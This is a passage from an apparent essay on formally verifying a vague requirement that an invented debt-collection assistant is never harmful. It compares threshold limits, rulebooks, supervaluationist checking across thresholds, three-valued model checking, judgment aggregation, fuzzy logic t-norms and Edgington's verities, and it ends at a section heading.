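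The resulting system classified requests well, but its weights are an odd measure of what matters. Defamation got the highest weight of any harmful action, above harm to children. Unlikely effects got almost no weight, so a small chance of a catastrophe would hardly change the score. The system also treated all harms above "minor" as equally severe. Weights fitted in this way reflect what helps to predict the labels, not how bad each harm is. Li and colleagues warn that simply adding up harms and benefits won't be enough for safe decisions, and that some values may not be comparable.

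*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of making people choose between two alternatives without letting them call the two incomparable. The resulting labels may hide incomparability, and weights fitted to them will look more definite than people's judgments are.

### Three ways to write the specification

The lender could limit one combined number, set a separate limit for each dimension, or use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of conversations and reports others as incomparable. To compare the two kinds of limit, suppose the combined rule requires the average of the three scores to stay below 50, and the separate rule requires each score to stay below 60:

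| Distress | Financial loss | Loss of autonomy | Average | Combined limit | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15 | 15 | 40 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | Forbidden | Allowed |

If the scores are combined into a weighted average, the verifier can prove that the average never reaches 50, in the same way as for the pressure score. The proof accounts for harms that build up across dimensions. But it allows severe distress as long as the other scores are low, and it covers only the weights that the verifier checks.

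With separate limits, the verifier proves that each score stays below its own limit. This needs no weights or exchange rates, and it works even for an ordinal scale. It also fits a proposal by the linguist Galit Sassoon, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss. On this view, people are healthy only if they reach the threshold on every dimension of health, but sick if they reach the threshold on any dimension of sickness. "Harmful" seems to work like "sick". D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that the proposal gives bad results for comparisons. If two people tie on one dimension, the first counts as at least as sick as the second, even if the second is sicker on every other dimension. That is a serious problem for a theory of "sicker", but a requirement that the assistant is never harmful doesn't involve the comparison "more harmful".

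The main weakness of separate limits is that they miss cases where several moderate harms are serious together, as in the conversation with three scores of 55. Adding a limit on the average helps only if that limit is lower than the separate ones, because an average is never higher than its largest component. An average also doesn't reflect the number of harms, so ten different harms at 30 each have the same average as a single harm at 30. A plain sum would count all ten, but it depends on how finely the engineers divide harm, since splitting distress into fear and shame could count the same suffering twice.

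Self-driving car engineers have developed partial orders called rulebooks. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority but can leave some unranked, which is why *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes it as a partial specification. In Wongpiromsarn's example, from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding collisions has priority over using turn signals correctly, while the safety of property and the safety of animals may be incomparable. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. This way of comparing outcomes never produces cycles.

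The lender could give threats of violence priority over everything else and leave distress and financial loss unranked. If neither X nor Y contains a threat, they are incomparable under the rulebook. Wongpiromsarn says that weighted sums correspond to rules of equal rank, but under the definition above, equal rank doesn't allow trade-offs either. To allow them, the engineers would have to merge distress and financial loss into one weighted rule.

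With a rulebook, the verifier can prove that the assistant never sends a message when a strictly better one is available. This proof doesn't show that the message is harmless, because every available message might be bad. It also doesn't help the assistant choose between incomparable messages, since neither is strictly better. Wongpiromsarn also gives each rule a threshold and ignores any risk below it, which in effect brings back the separate limits.

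Another way to handle unranked rules is to list every complete order of priority that fits the rulebook. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that earlier researchers did this. X is worse if distress comes first, and Y is worse if financial loss does. This treats the choice between them more like vagueness, which is how D'Ambrosio and Hedden think we should usually understand apparent incomparability. The amount of computation grows quickly, because ten unranked rules have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

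To require that the assistant is never harmful, the lender should probably combine separate limits with a lower limit on the average. Together they forbid both conversations in the table, and the separate limits still hold if someone disputes the weights. A rulebook is more useful for choosing among the messages the limits allow, and the assistant can refer incomparable options to staff.

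## Verifying against every admissible threshold

The lender's engineers now have a range of acceptable thresholds, from 40 to 60, and perhaps a range of acceptable weights for different kinds of harm. They could pick one value from each range and verify against those values. A supervaluationist alternative is to prove the requirement for every acceptable value.

### Fine's theory

Kit Fine gave supervaluationism its best-known form in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), which describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. The rules for using "bald" settle some cases and leave others open, and speakers could settle the open ones without contradicting those already settled. Each way of settling them all is a precisification. Fine equates truth with supertruth, which is truth on every precisification, on the principle that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". A sentence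 is false if it is false on every precisification, and it falls into a truth-value gap if precisifications disagree.

An obvious alternative is to add a third truth value, "indefinite", and calculate the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. Fine argues against this with the example of a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. But "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, because it only repeats that the blob is pink. Both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", so no rule based only on the values of the parts can give the correct value for both.

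Fine calls such logical links among borderline cases penumbral connections. Some link different words, such as "pink" and "red". Others link different cases of the same word, so that if one borderline man is bald, a man with fewer hairs is bald too. In the invented debt-collection example, "if a conversation at p = 48 is harmful, so is one at p = 52" is supertrue because 52 reaches every threshold that 48 reaches, even though neither half of the sentence is true or false by itself.

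Fine also requires that a true sentence stay true when people make their words more precise. This helps the lender because, if a regulator later fixes the threshold at 45, everything the engineers have proved for the whole range still holds.

### Three possible results

To turn the theory into a procedure, the engineers write the requirement with the threshold t left as a variable. They then report one of three results:

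1. **Met.** The requirement holds for every t from 40 to 60.
2. **Violated.** For every t from 40 to 60, the assistant can break the requirement.
3. **Gap.** The requirement holds for some thresholds and fails for others.

Suppose the guard keeps p below 50, scores and thresholds are whole numbers, and some conversation reaches 49. "The assistant is never harmful" is then false for thresholds from 40 to 49 and true for thresholds from 50 to 60, so the result is a gap. Reporting only the gap would omit useful information, because the engineers also know exactly which thresholds the assistant satisfies.

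This procedure gives a stronger soundness guarantee than a check against one threshold. If it returns "met", no one who accepts a threshold in the range can find a violation. The guarantee does not extend to thresholds outside the range, such as 35.

### When one or two checks are enough

Whole-number thresholds from 40 to 60 give 21 precisifications, and adding weights multiplies them. The engineers can often skip most of these. "Never harmful" gets easier to satisfy as the threshold rises, so 40 is the strictest. If p stays below 40 in every state the assistant can reach, it stays below the other thresholds too, and one proof covers all 21. To find out whether the requirement fails on every threshold, the engineers only need to look for a conversation in which p reaches 60.

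Which threshold is strictest depends on the requirement. For "staff review every harmful conversation", it is 40, because that counts the most conversations as harmful. For "staff review only harmful conversations", it is 60, because that counts the fewest. The engineers have to work this out for each requirement before they choose a threshold to check.

A similar shortcut works for weights. Suppose the combined score for distress and financial loss is h = wD + (1 − w)L, where any weight w from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable. Because h is linear in w, its value at any acceptable weight lies between its values at 0.3 and 0.7. If h is below 40 at both of those weights, it is below 40 at every acceptable weight. With three kinds of harm and linear limits on the weights, the acceptable weights form a polygon, and checking its corners is enough.

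The shortcut works for proving that the assistant is never harmful, but not for proving that it breaks the requirement on every weight. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the assistant can produce only these two conversations:

| Conversation | Distress | Financial loss | h at w = 0.3 | h at w = 0.5 | h at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 38 | 50 | 62 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 62 | 50 | 38 |

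At each extreme weight, one of the conversations is harmful, but at 0.5 neither is. An engineer who checked only the extremes would report a violation at every weight, when the correct result is a gap.

### Send or withhold

Some requirements can't be supertrue however well the engineers build the assistant. Suppose the lender writes, "Send the message if it is not harmful, and withhold it if it is." A message counts as harmful if sending it would bring p to the threshold or above. The assistant has drafted one that would bring p to 50:

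| | Threshold of 45 | Threshold of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends it | Violated | Met |
| Assistant withholds it | Met | Violated |

Whether or not the assistant sends this message, the result is a gap. Tossing a coin or passing the decision to a member of staff doesn't help, because the message still ends up either sent or not sent. The requirement can be supertrue only if the assistant never drafts a message that would put p in the range 40 to 59.

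"Never harmful" avoided this problem because it is only a prohibition. The new requirement also obliges the assistant to send everything harmless, so a low threshold is strictest for the prohibition and a high threshold is strictest for the obligation to send.

Fine's "definitely" operator offers a repair. "Definitely A" is true if A is true on every admissible precisification, and false otherwise. "Definitely harmful" therefore means that p is at least 60, and "definitely not harmful" means that p is below 40, whichever threshold one has in mind. (This assumes that the range has exact ends, although "admissible" may itself be vague.) The lender can now choose among three exact requirements:

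| Requirement | p below 40 | p from 40 to 59 | p of 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send only if definitely not harmful | Send | Withhold | Withhold |
| Withhold only if definitely harmful | Send | Send | Withhold |
| Send if definitely not harmful, withhold if definitely harmful | Send | Either | Withhold |

The assistant can satisfy any of these, but each gives up part of what the lender originally asked for. The most cautious version guarantees that the assistant never sends a harmful message, on any threshold, but not that harmless messages get through. If the threshold is 55, a message at 50 isn't harmful, and the customer may miss a blunt but useful warning about a deadline. The second version has the opposite fault, since it lets through a message at 50 that is harmful if the threshold is 45. The third permits anything in the borderline region, so proving that the assistant meets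 it doesn't show how the assistant handles those cases.

All three also draw a sharp line at 40, at 60 or at both. The cautious version seems the natural choice for an assistant whose main requirement is never to be harmful, but the lender should say that it is deliberately blocking some messages that are arguably fine.

### Models with unknown parts

Computer scientists have developed much the same idea for models with missing information. *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2018) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer hasn't decided whether it sucks up dust while moving. The model marks that fact as unknown, so the requirement that the robot suck only after reaching the cleaning site is "possibly satisfied". A completion of the model replaces every unknown with true or false, much as a precisification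 settles every borderline case.

Three-valued model checking calculates directly with unknown values. The negation of an unknown is unknown. "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, in the order false, unknown, true, and "A or B" takes the higher. Fine's blob argument is an objection to rules of this kind, and these rules produce the same kind of error. If "harmful" is unknown, so is "not harmful", so the method returns "unknown" for "harmful or not harmful".

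Bruns and Godefroid's *Generalized Model Checking* defines a thorough semantics, in which a requirement is true if it holds on every completion of the model, false if it fails on every completion, and unknown if the completions disagree. "Harmful or not harmful" is then true, because every completion makes one half true.

The same thing happens in real program analysis. *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, by Yorsh, Reps and colleagues, studies programs that store data in linked lists, where each item points to the next. It represents all lists of two or more items by a small model with one node for the first item and a summary node for all the rest. The link between the two nodes is marked "unknown", because the first item points to only one of the items in the summary node. Three-valued evaluation therefore returns "unknown" for the claim that the first item points to another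 item. The right answer is "true", because every list with at least two items has such a link.

Yorsh and colleagues call their approach "supervaluational semantics", and they implement it with an automatic theorem prover. They first write a formula that describes exactly the cases the partial model covers. Then:

1. They ask the prover whether the description implies the requirement. If it does, the result is "true".
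2. If not, they ask whether the description implies that the requirement is false. If it does, the result is "false".
3. If neither holds, the result is "unknown".

The prover SPASS confirmed that the answer to the linked-list question is "true". For the debt collector, the description would include "t is from 40 to 60", "a conversation is harmful exactly when its score is at least t", and whatever the engineers have proved about the scores the assistant can reach.

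The logic that Yorsh and colleagues use is undecidable, so the prover may run forever. Engineers can set a time limit and return "unknown" when it expires, but some of those answers will be needlessly vague. SPASS also failed to confirm that every list has a last item, because it allowed for infinite lists, which can't exist in a computer's memory. These failures make the method less informative but not unsound, since whenever SPASS did find a proof, the result held for all the real lists. The lender's problem is easier in one respect, because comparing scores with a threshold needs only simple arithmetic, for which there are procedures that always finish.

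### What the extra precision costs

Bruns and Godefroid show that engineers can do three-valued checking by running an ordinary model checker at most twice, once pessimistically, counting every unknown as false, and once optimistically, counting every unknown as true. A requirement is true if it passes the pessimistic run, false if it fails the optimistic run, and unknown otherwise.

Before these runs, the method rewrites the requirement so that "not harmful" becomes a separate basic statement. The pessimistic run then counts both "harmful" and "not harmful" as false, which no threshold could do, so the method fails to verify "harmful or not harmful". For a requirement that uses only one of the two, such as "never harmful", it gives the same answer as the thorough method.

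For other requirements, thorough semantics can take far more time. The difficult part is determining whether *some* completion satisfies the requirement. Linear temporal logic is a standard language for requirements about the order of events, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For this logic, Bruns and Godefroid stated in 2000 that the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the requirement, in the worst case, and with the square of the size of the model.

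*LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* (Godefroid and Piterman, 2009) corrected this. The running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement. For comparison, 2⁵ is 32, while 2 to the power of 2⁵ is more than 4 billion. The time is still polynomial in the size of the model, but the exponent depends on the requirement and can be higher than two. The mistake was to use an automaton that guesses how a run will continue. A state can have several continuations, and a single guess may not suit them all, so the original method could miss a completion that works. An automaton that never guesses avoids this, but it can be exponentially larger.

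The correction matters less to the lender than one might expect. Godefroid and Piterman explain that engineers can prove a requirement holds on *every* completion by building a model that includes all the possible ways of filling in the unknowns and running an ordinary check on it. This task is in the same complexity class as normal model checking for this logic. Engineers face a computationally harder question only if the check fails and they want to know whether the requirement fails on every completion or just on some. Even then, for safety requirements such as "never harmful", whose violations always show up after finitely many steps, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

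### Keeping borderline cases connected

There is a trap in treating "harmful" as an unknown fact about each conversation. Suppose conversation A has a score of 48 and conversation B has a score of 52, and the engineers mark "A is harmful" and "B is harmful" as unknown. A program that fills in the unknowns independently will consider four completions:

| A is harmful | B is harmful | Does any threshold give this result? |
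|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, 40 to 48 |
| No | Yes | Yes, 49 to 52 |
| No | No | Yes, 53 to 60 |
| Yes | No | None |

The last completion makes "if A is harmful, so is B" false, so even thorough semantics returns "unknown" for this supertrue sentence. The program does not preserve the penumbral connection between A and B. With one conversation at each whole-number score from 40 to 59, there are 20 unknowns and more than a million completions, of which only 21 correspond to a threshold.

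The engineers can fix this by adding the missing connections as constraints. Yorsh and colleagues do something similar with an "integrity formula", which rules out arrangements that no computer memory could contain, such as an item that points to two next items. For the debt collector, the simplest constraint is a single t that stays the same within and across conversations. If the specification also uses related words, such as "acceptable", the engineers need to say how these are connected to "harmful", for example that no conversation is both.

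Leaving out a connection can't make the engineers wrongly report a requirement as met, because a requirement that holds on every completion also holds on the 21 genuine ones. But it can make them report gaps that don't exist, and then block messages or redesign the assistant unnecessarily.

### Why not let the thresholds vote?

Requiring unanimity may seem too strict, and one could instead accept a verdict on which 20 of the 21 thresholds agree. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, examine this kind of proposal using the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how to combine several sets of yes-or-no judgments into one. They treat each precisification as a perspective that assigns true or false to every sentence, and ask how overall truth depends on these perspectives.

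Majority voting can contradict itself. List and colleagues give a table in which two sentences each win a majority but their conjunction doesn't. The lender can run into the same pattern if both the weights and the threshold are open. Suppose conversation X scores 70 for distress and 20 for financial loss, while Y scores 20 and 70:

| Perspective | X is harmful | Y is harmful | X and Y are both harmful |
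|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, threshold 40 | True | True | True |
| w = 0.7, threshold 50 | True | False | False |
| w = 0.3, threshold 50 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |
| Supervaluationism | Neither | Neither | Neither |

X can be harmful under most admissible thresholds, and Y can be harmful under most of them, without both being harmful under most of them. This is a serious problem for verification because engineers constantly prove small results separately and then combine them.

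A higher quota doesn't remove the problem. If there are 20 requirements and each of 20 perspectives rejects exactly one, a different one in each case, then every requirement has the support of 95% of the perspectives, yet no perspective accepts all 20. List and colleagues show that a high enough quota prevents outright contradictions, and that the quota needed depends on how the sentences are logically connected. But only a quota of 100%, which is the supervaluationist standard, guarantees that whatever follows from true sentences is also true.

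Their main theorem generalizes this. It shows that supervaluationism is the only way of combining perspectives that meets five conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of logically consistent and complete perspectives (unrestricted domain).
2. Whatever follows logically from true sentences is also true (consequence-closed truth).
3. If all the perspectives agree about everything, their shared view is the overall view (global unanimity preservation).
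4. Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which perspectives accept that sentence (sentence-wise independence).
5. Every perspective can make a difference in at least some situation (sensitivity).

The proof uses independence to define a set of perspectives as "winning" for a sentence if the sentence is true whenever exactly those perspectives accept it. The logical connections between sentences ensure that the same sets win for every sentence. Suppose two different sets win. Let exactly the members of one accept A, and exactly the members of the other accept B. Then A and B are both true, so "A and B" is true too. But only the perspectives in both sets accept "A and B", so their overlap also wins. With finitely many perspectives, we can keep taking overlaps until we reach the smallest winning set. A sentence is true exactly when every perspective in that set accepts it. Sensitivity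 then means that the set includes every perspective.

List and colleagues prove that if every sentence must be true or false, as in classical logic, no method can meet all the other conditions. If we drop sensitivity, the only methods left are those that pick one perspective and ignore the rest. This is because two perspectives in the smallest winning set could disagree about a sentence and leave it neither true nor false, so the set can have only one member. List and colleagues see this as the structure of epistemicism, on which one boundary is correct even though nobody knows which. Arrow's theorem, which makes it hard to combine kinds of harm, follows from the same result.

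These theorems are strong reasons to avoid voting in general, but they don't rule it out for the simple debt-collection example. The first condition requires a method that can handle any combination of perspectives, including combinations that no set of thresholds would produce. With a single pressure score, the perspectives can be ordered by their thresholds. List and colleagues show that majority voting is then consistent and gives the same verdicts as the middle perspective. For whole-number thresholds from 40 to 60, the middle one is 50, so using majority voting would amount to the lender choosing 50, with the same drawbacks.

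The result about a single privileged perspective also requires a finite number of perspectives, so it fails if t can be any real number from 40 to 60. The theorem that singles out supervaluationism still holds with infinitely many perspectives.

### True that there is one, but not which one

A well-known oddity of supervaluationism is that it can make "there is an n such that..." true without making the claim true of any particular n. "There is a whole-number score n such that a conversation at n is not harmful and one at n + 1 is" is supertrue because every threshold provides such an n, but there is no particular n of which this is supertrue. Similarly, "some threshold is the right one" is supertrue because each precisification counts its own threshold as right, but "50 is the right one" is not supertrue.

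Many people find this hard to accept because they think that if there is a sharp boundary, it must be somewhere. Fine replies with an analogy to ambiguity. If John has gone to the river bank and not to a bank that handles money, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings of "bank", but "John went to the bank" is true on only one. A different half of the first sentence makes it true on each meaning. Fine thinks that the boundary's location similarly changes from one precisification to another. He admits that the result is counterintuitive, but argues that penumbral connections require it.

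This reply shows that the view is coherent, though I doubt many people who find the sentence false will change their minds.

A "some" claim can be supertrue even when it isn't supertrue of any particular instance, so an engineer can't rely on it to pick one out. In the send-or-withhold requirement, it is supertrue that one of the two actions is correct for a message at p = 50, but neither action is supertruly correct, so the assistant can't use that fact to choose between them. "Never harmful" is safer in this respect because it is a claim about all conversations and doesn't depend on finding a particular one.

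### Which inferences are safe?

The "definitely" operator also affects which arguments are valid. An argument is globally valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever its premises are. It is locally valid if, on each precisification, its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi 2007) compares these with several other definitions. For arguments with one conclusion and no "definitely", global and local validity agree with each other and with classical logic.

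They come apart over the step from "harmful" to "definitely harmful". This step is globally valid, because if "harmful" is supertrue, then it is true on every threshold, which is what "definitely harmful" means. It isn't locally valid, because at p = 50 a threshold of 45 makes the conversation harmful but not definitely harmful. Once we accept the step as valid, four familiar rules of classical reasoning fail. Each of these counterexamples uses a conversation at p = 50:

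- **Conditional proof.** "Harmful" entails "definitely harmful", but "if it is harmful, it is definitely harmful" is not supertrue.
- **Contraposition.** "Not definitely harmful" is supertrue, but "not harmful" doesn't follow from it.
- **Indirect proof.** "Harmful but not definitely harmful" leads to a contradiction, yet its denial is not supertrue.
- **Proof by cases.** "Harmful" and "not harmful" each entail "definitely harmful or definitely not harmful". "Harmful or not harmful" is supertrue, but the conclusion is false.

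An engineer could easily make the last mistake when arguing that the cautious guard, which sends a message only if it is definitely not harmful, meets the original send-or-withhold requirement. The engineer might say, "Either the message is harmful or it isn't. If it is harmful, the guard withholds it, as required. If it isn't harmful, it is definitely not harmful, so the guard sends it, as required." Each case looks fine under global validity, but the conclusion isn't supertrue for a message at p = 50.

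The philosopher Rosanna Keefe proposed weaker rules that avoid these failures. For example, if B follows from A, her version of conditional proof concludes only "if definitely A, then B". Varzi reports an objection from Brian Weatherson that these rules are too weak to replace the classical ones, since they can't even prove that "q or p" follows from "p or q".

Varzi prefers local validity, which keeps all four classical rules because it blocks the step from "harmful" to "definitely harmful". Timothy Williamson and others object that this departs from supervaluationism, since the definition doesn't use supertruth. Varzi replies that we often reason from premises that have no definite truth value. Someone who isn't sure whether x counts as small can still reason that, if it does, anything smaller than x does too. Varzi also points out that we can define global validity in terms of local validity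 if we need it.

Local validity suits verification because it matches how an engineer would naturally write the proof. The proof begins "let t be any threshold from 40 to 60" and then uses ordinary classical logic with t held fixed. If the argument works without assuming anything else about t, its conclusion holds for the whole range. The engineer can then add "definitely" to that conclusion, but not to an assumption in the middle of the proof.

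## Scoring requirements with fuzzy logic

A check against every threshold returns a gap for conversations at both p = 41 and p = 59, although the first is close to acceptable and the second close to plainly harmful. Fuzzy logic preserves this difference by giving each sentence a degree of truth from 0 to 1. In the invented debt-collection example, where the degree is (p − 40)/20, "this conversation is harmful" is 0.05 true at p = 41 and 0.95 true at p = 59.

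Scores also help with training. A neural network learns through many small changes that each improve a score slightly, and a requirement that is either met or violated doesn't show which small changes would help.

### Degrees of truth and t-norms

The pressure score measures how much harm there is in a conversation, while the degree of truth measures how well the word "harmful" fits it. Conversations at p = 60 and p = 100 are both harmful to degree 1, although the second is much worse. The degree of truth also differs from the probability that some hidden fact will turn up, because a reviewer can know everything about a conversation at p = 50 and still give "harmful" a degree of 0.5.

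Fuzzy logic calculates the degree of a compound sentence from the degrees of its parts alone. If A has degree a, "not A" usually has degree 1 − a. For "A and B" it uses a t-norm, a function with a few basic properties. The order and grouping of the parts make no difference, raising one part never lowers the result, and adding a completely true sentence changes nothing. These are the three best-known t-norms, each with its matching "or":

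| T-norm | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | the lower of a and b | the higher of a and b |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | a + b, or 1 if that is more than 1 |

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. In two of these logics, Gödel and product, "not A" has degree 1 if A is completely false and 0 otherwise. "Not harmful" would then be completely false at p = 41, where "harmful" has a degree of only 0.05. The rule 1 − a suits the lender much better, because it gives "not harmful" a degree of 0.95 at that point.

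### Three sentences that go wrong

Take a milder conversation at p = 48, where "harmful" has degree 0.4, and a harsher one at p = 50, where it has degree 0.5:

| Sentence | Expected | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harsher one is harmful or not harmful | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The milder one is harmful and the harsher one is not | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The harsher one is harmful, and the harsher one is harmful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

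A specification that divides conversations into harmful and not harmful should cover all of them, but under the minimum or the product, the claim that it covers this conversation is only partly true. In *Vagueness and Formal Fuzzy Logic*, Gerla (2017) quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher F. J. Pelletier, who argues that fuzzy logic does not extend classical logic, because "A or not A" is a theorem of classical logic but not of fuzzy logic.

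The sentence about the two conversations breaks a penumbral connection, so it should be plainly false. The minimum gives it a truth value of 0.4, the same as the claim that the milder conversation is harmful. The product gives a lower value that is still above 0, and Łukasiewicz's t-norm correctly gives 0.

But Łukasiewicz's t-norm fails badly when a requirement appears twice. Suppose the lender's own policy and an industry code both require that conversations not be harmful. At p = 50, a conversation meets each requirement to degree 0.5 but meets the two together to degree 0, even though the second requirement adds nothing to the first. Large specifications often contain duplicates because teams copy requirements from several documents.

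A different t-norm won't solve the problem, because Fine's argument about the pink and red blob works against infinitely many truth values as well as against three. At p = 50, "harmful" and "not harmful" both have degree 0.5, so every t-norm gives "harmful and harmful" the same degree as "harmful and not harmful". The engineers therefore lose something a specification needs whichever t-norm they choose.

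The engineers could use more than one "and". Łukasiewicz logic has a second one, which takes the minimum of the two degrees, so they could use that for duplicates and the stricter one for contradictions. But they would then have to work out how the two sentences are related every time they wrote "and", and the appeal of calculating with degrees was that nobody would have to do this.

### Smith's defence

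Nicholas Smith's *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) defends degrees of truth. According to Fermüller's review of the book (2010), Smith defines vagueness by a principle of Closeness: if two things are very similar in the respects that matter to a vague word, then applying the word to each gives sentences that are very similar in respect of truth. The fuzzy account satisfies Closeness because one point of pressure changes the degree of "harmful" by at most 0.05. A sharp threshold at 50 violates it because "harmful" goes from completely false at 49 to completely true at 50. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, explains that Smith uses Closeness to derive the familiar signs of vagueness, including borderline cases and the persuasiveness of sorites arguments, whose steps people accept because each is very nearly true.

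Smith also replies to the charge that fuzzy logic loses classical reasoning. He calls an argument valid if its conclusion is at least 0.5 true whenever all its premises are more than 0.5 true. If "and" takes the lower of two degrees of truth, "or" takes the higher, and "not" changes a degree a to 1 − a, then exactly the classically valid arguments pass this test. "Harmful or not harmful" counts as a logical truth because its degree never falls below 0.5.

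Fermüller thinks this approach has serious drawbacks. Valid arguments no longer preserve a fixed standard of truth, because premises must be more than half true while conclusions need only be at least half true. Engineers can't ignore this difference, because "harmful and not harmful" is exactly 0.5 true at p = 50. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who accepted 0.5 as enough for a premise could prove that a polite reminder is harmful. The system also stops matching classical logic if the engineers add Łukasiewicz's version of "if". And a guarantee that a conclusion is at least half true is much weaker than most people expect from a proof.

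Other defenders question the intuitions behind the three failures. People rarely have a reason to say that a borderline conversation is both harmful and not harmful, so their reactions to the sentence may be weak evidence of what "and" means. This is a reasonable defence of fuzzy logic as an account of English, but it doesn't help the lender. A program that gives "the milder one is harmful and the harsher one is not" a degree of 0.4 may block the wrong message, whatever English speakers think of the sentence.

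Another objection is that exact degrees are artificially precise. Fermüller's example is that nobody who calls Peter a rather nice guy means that he is nice to degree 0.873. Smith replies that language allows a whole set of acceptable assignments of degrees rather than fixing a single one. He calls this view fuzzy plurivaluationism.

The choice of assignment affects which scores are allowed. Suppose the lender requires "not harmful" to be at least 0.7 true. On the straight line from 40 to 60, this allows scores up to 46. If the engineers square the degree of "harmful", the curve rises more slowly at first, and the same requirement allows whole-number scores up to 50. The engineers have to choose a curve and a minimum degree, which together set a sharp threshold. If they follow Smith and accept many curves, they have to check the requirement against each of them, much as a supervaluationist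 checks thresholds.

### Edgington's verities

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington keeps degrees, which she calls verities, but denies that the verity of "A and B" depends only on the verities of A and B. Decock and Douven (2017) describe verities as degrees of closeness to clear truth that have the formal structure of probabilities. The verity of "A and B" is therefore the verity of A multiplied by the verity of B *given* A.

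Spreading the thresholds evenly from 40 to 60 gives suitable numbers for the debt collector. The verity of a sentence is the share of thresholds that make it true. A conversation at p = 48 is harmful for thresholds from 40 to 48, which make up 8/20 of the range, so "harmful" has verity 0.4, the same as its fuzzy degree. A conversation at p = 50 is not harmful for thresholds above 50, so "not harmful" has verity 0.5. No threshold is both at most 48 and above 50, so "the milder one is harmful and the harsher one is not" has verity 0, as it should.

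The other two sentences also get the right values. The harsher conversation is either harmful or not harmful at every threshold, so the sentence saying this has a verity of 1. Saying twice that the conversation is harmful leaves the verity at 0.5.

This also explains where the t-norms go wrong, since each assumes one kind of relationship between claims and applies it everywhere. "The milder one is harmful" and "the harsher one is harmful" are true together for 0.4 of the thresholds, which is what the minimum gives. Łukasiewicz's t-norm is correct when one claim holds at low thresholds and the other at high ones, as with "the milder one is harmful" and "the harsher one is not". The product is correct when the claims are independent, as "harmful" and "long" might be.

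The drawback is that an engineer can't calculate the verity of a long requirement from the verities of its parts, and has to go back to the thresholds. Someone must also justify spreading the thresholds evenly. Decock and Douven note that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should be probabilities. They argue that verities come from how our concepts relate to each other in a conceptual space.

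Philosophers also dispute whether verities are truth values. Edgington says they aren't, and suggests that verities and classical semantics describe the same phenomenon without competing. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this, arguing that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how verities and truth values are related.

High verity isn't a safe standard for accepting requirements one at a time, for the same reason that being true on a large majority of thresholds isn't. Each one-point step of the sorites between 40 and 60 has verity 0.95, but all twenty together have verity 0. In *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, Keefe (2021) compares the sorites with the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in a book but also believes the book contains a mistake. Keefe asks whether the comparison supports degrees of truth and concludes that supervaluationism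 is a better guide to reasoning, which seems right for verification.

### Training a network towards a specification

Fuzzy logic is more useful for training systems than for certifying them. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, explain that networks trained only on data often violate requirements their designers care about. A differentiable logic translates a requirement into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Training then works like this:

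1. For each training example, the program searches nearby inputs for the one that violates the requirement most.
2. It adds the loss at that input to the ordinary loss for wrong predictions.
3. It calculates how the total would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient.
4. It adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats.

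Afterwards, the engineers run a separate verifier. If it finds a violation, they can train the network again on the same specification.

The choice of t-norm matters because it determines the gradient. Suppose a network meets one requirement to degree 0.3 and another to degree 0.4, and the second then improves to 0.5. The minimum stays at 0.3 and Łukasiewicz's t-norm stays at 0, so neither reflects the improvement. The product rises from 0.12 to 0.15. An "and" is *shadow-lifting* if it is differentiable and improving either part always improves the whole. Of these three t-norms, only the product has this property, and only when both degrees are above 0.

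Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no way of combining two real numbers can have all three of these properties:

- it is idempotent, so stating a requirement twice changes nothing;
- it is associative, so the grouping of requirements makes no difference;
- it is shadow-lifting.

To see why, let a and b be different scores, and let c = f(a, b) be their combined score. By associativity and idempotence, f(a, c) = f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b) = f(a, b). If raising the second score always raises the result, c must equal b. The same argument applied to the first score shows that c equals a. Then a equals b, which contradicts the assumption that they are different.

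Every differentiable logic therefore has to give up at least one of these properties. The minimum isn't shadow-lifting, and the product isn't idempotent. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in their scoring rule for Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for requirements about how quantities change over time. With their rule, engineers who combine two teams' requirements may get a different score depending on which requirements they combine first.

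### When a good score implies the property

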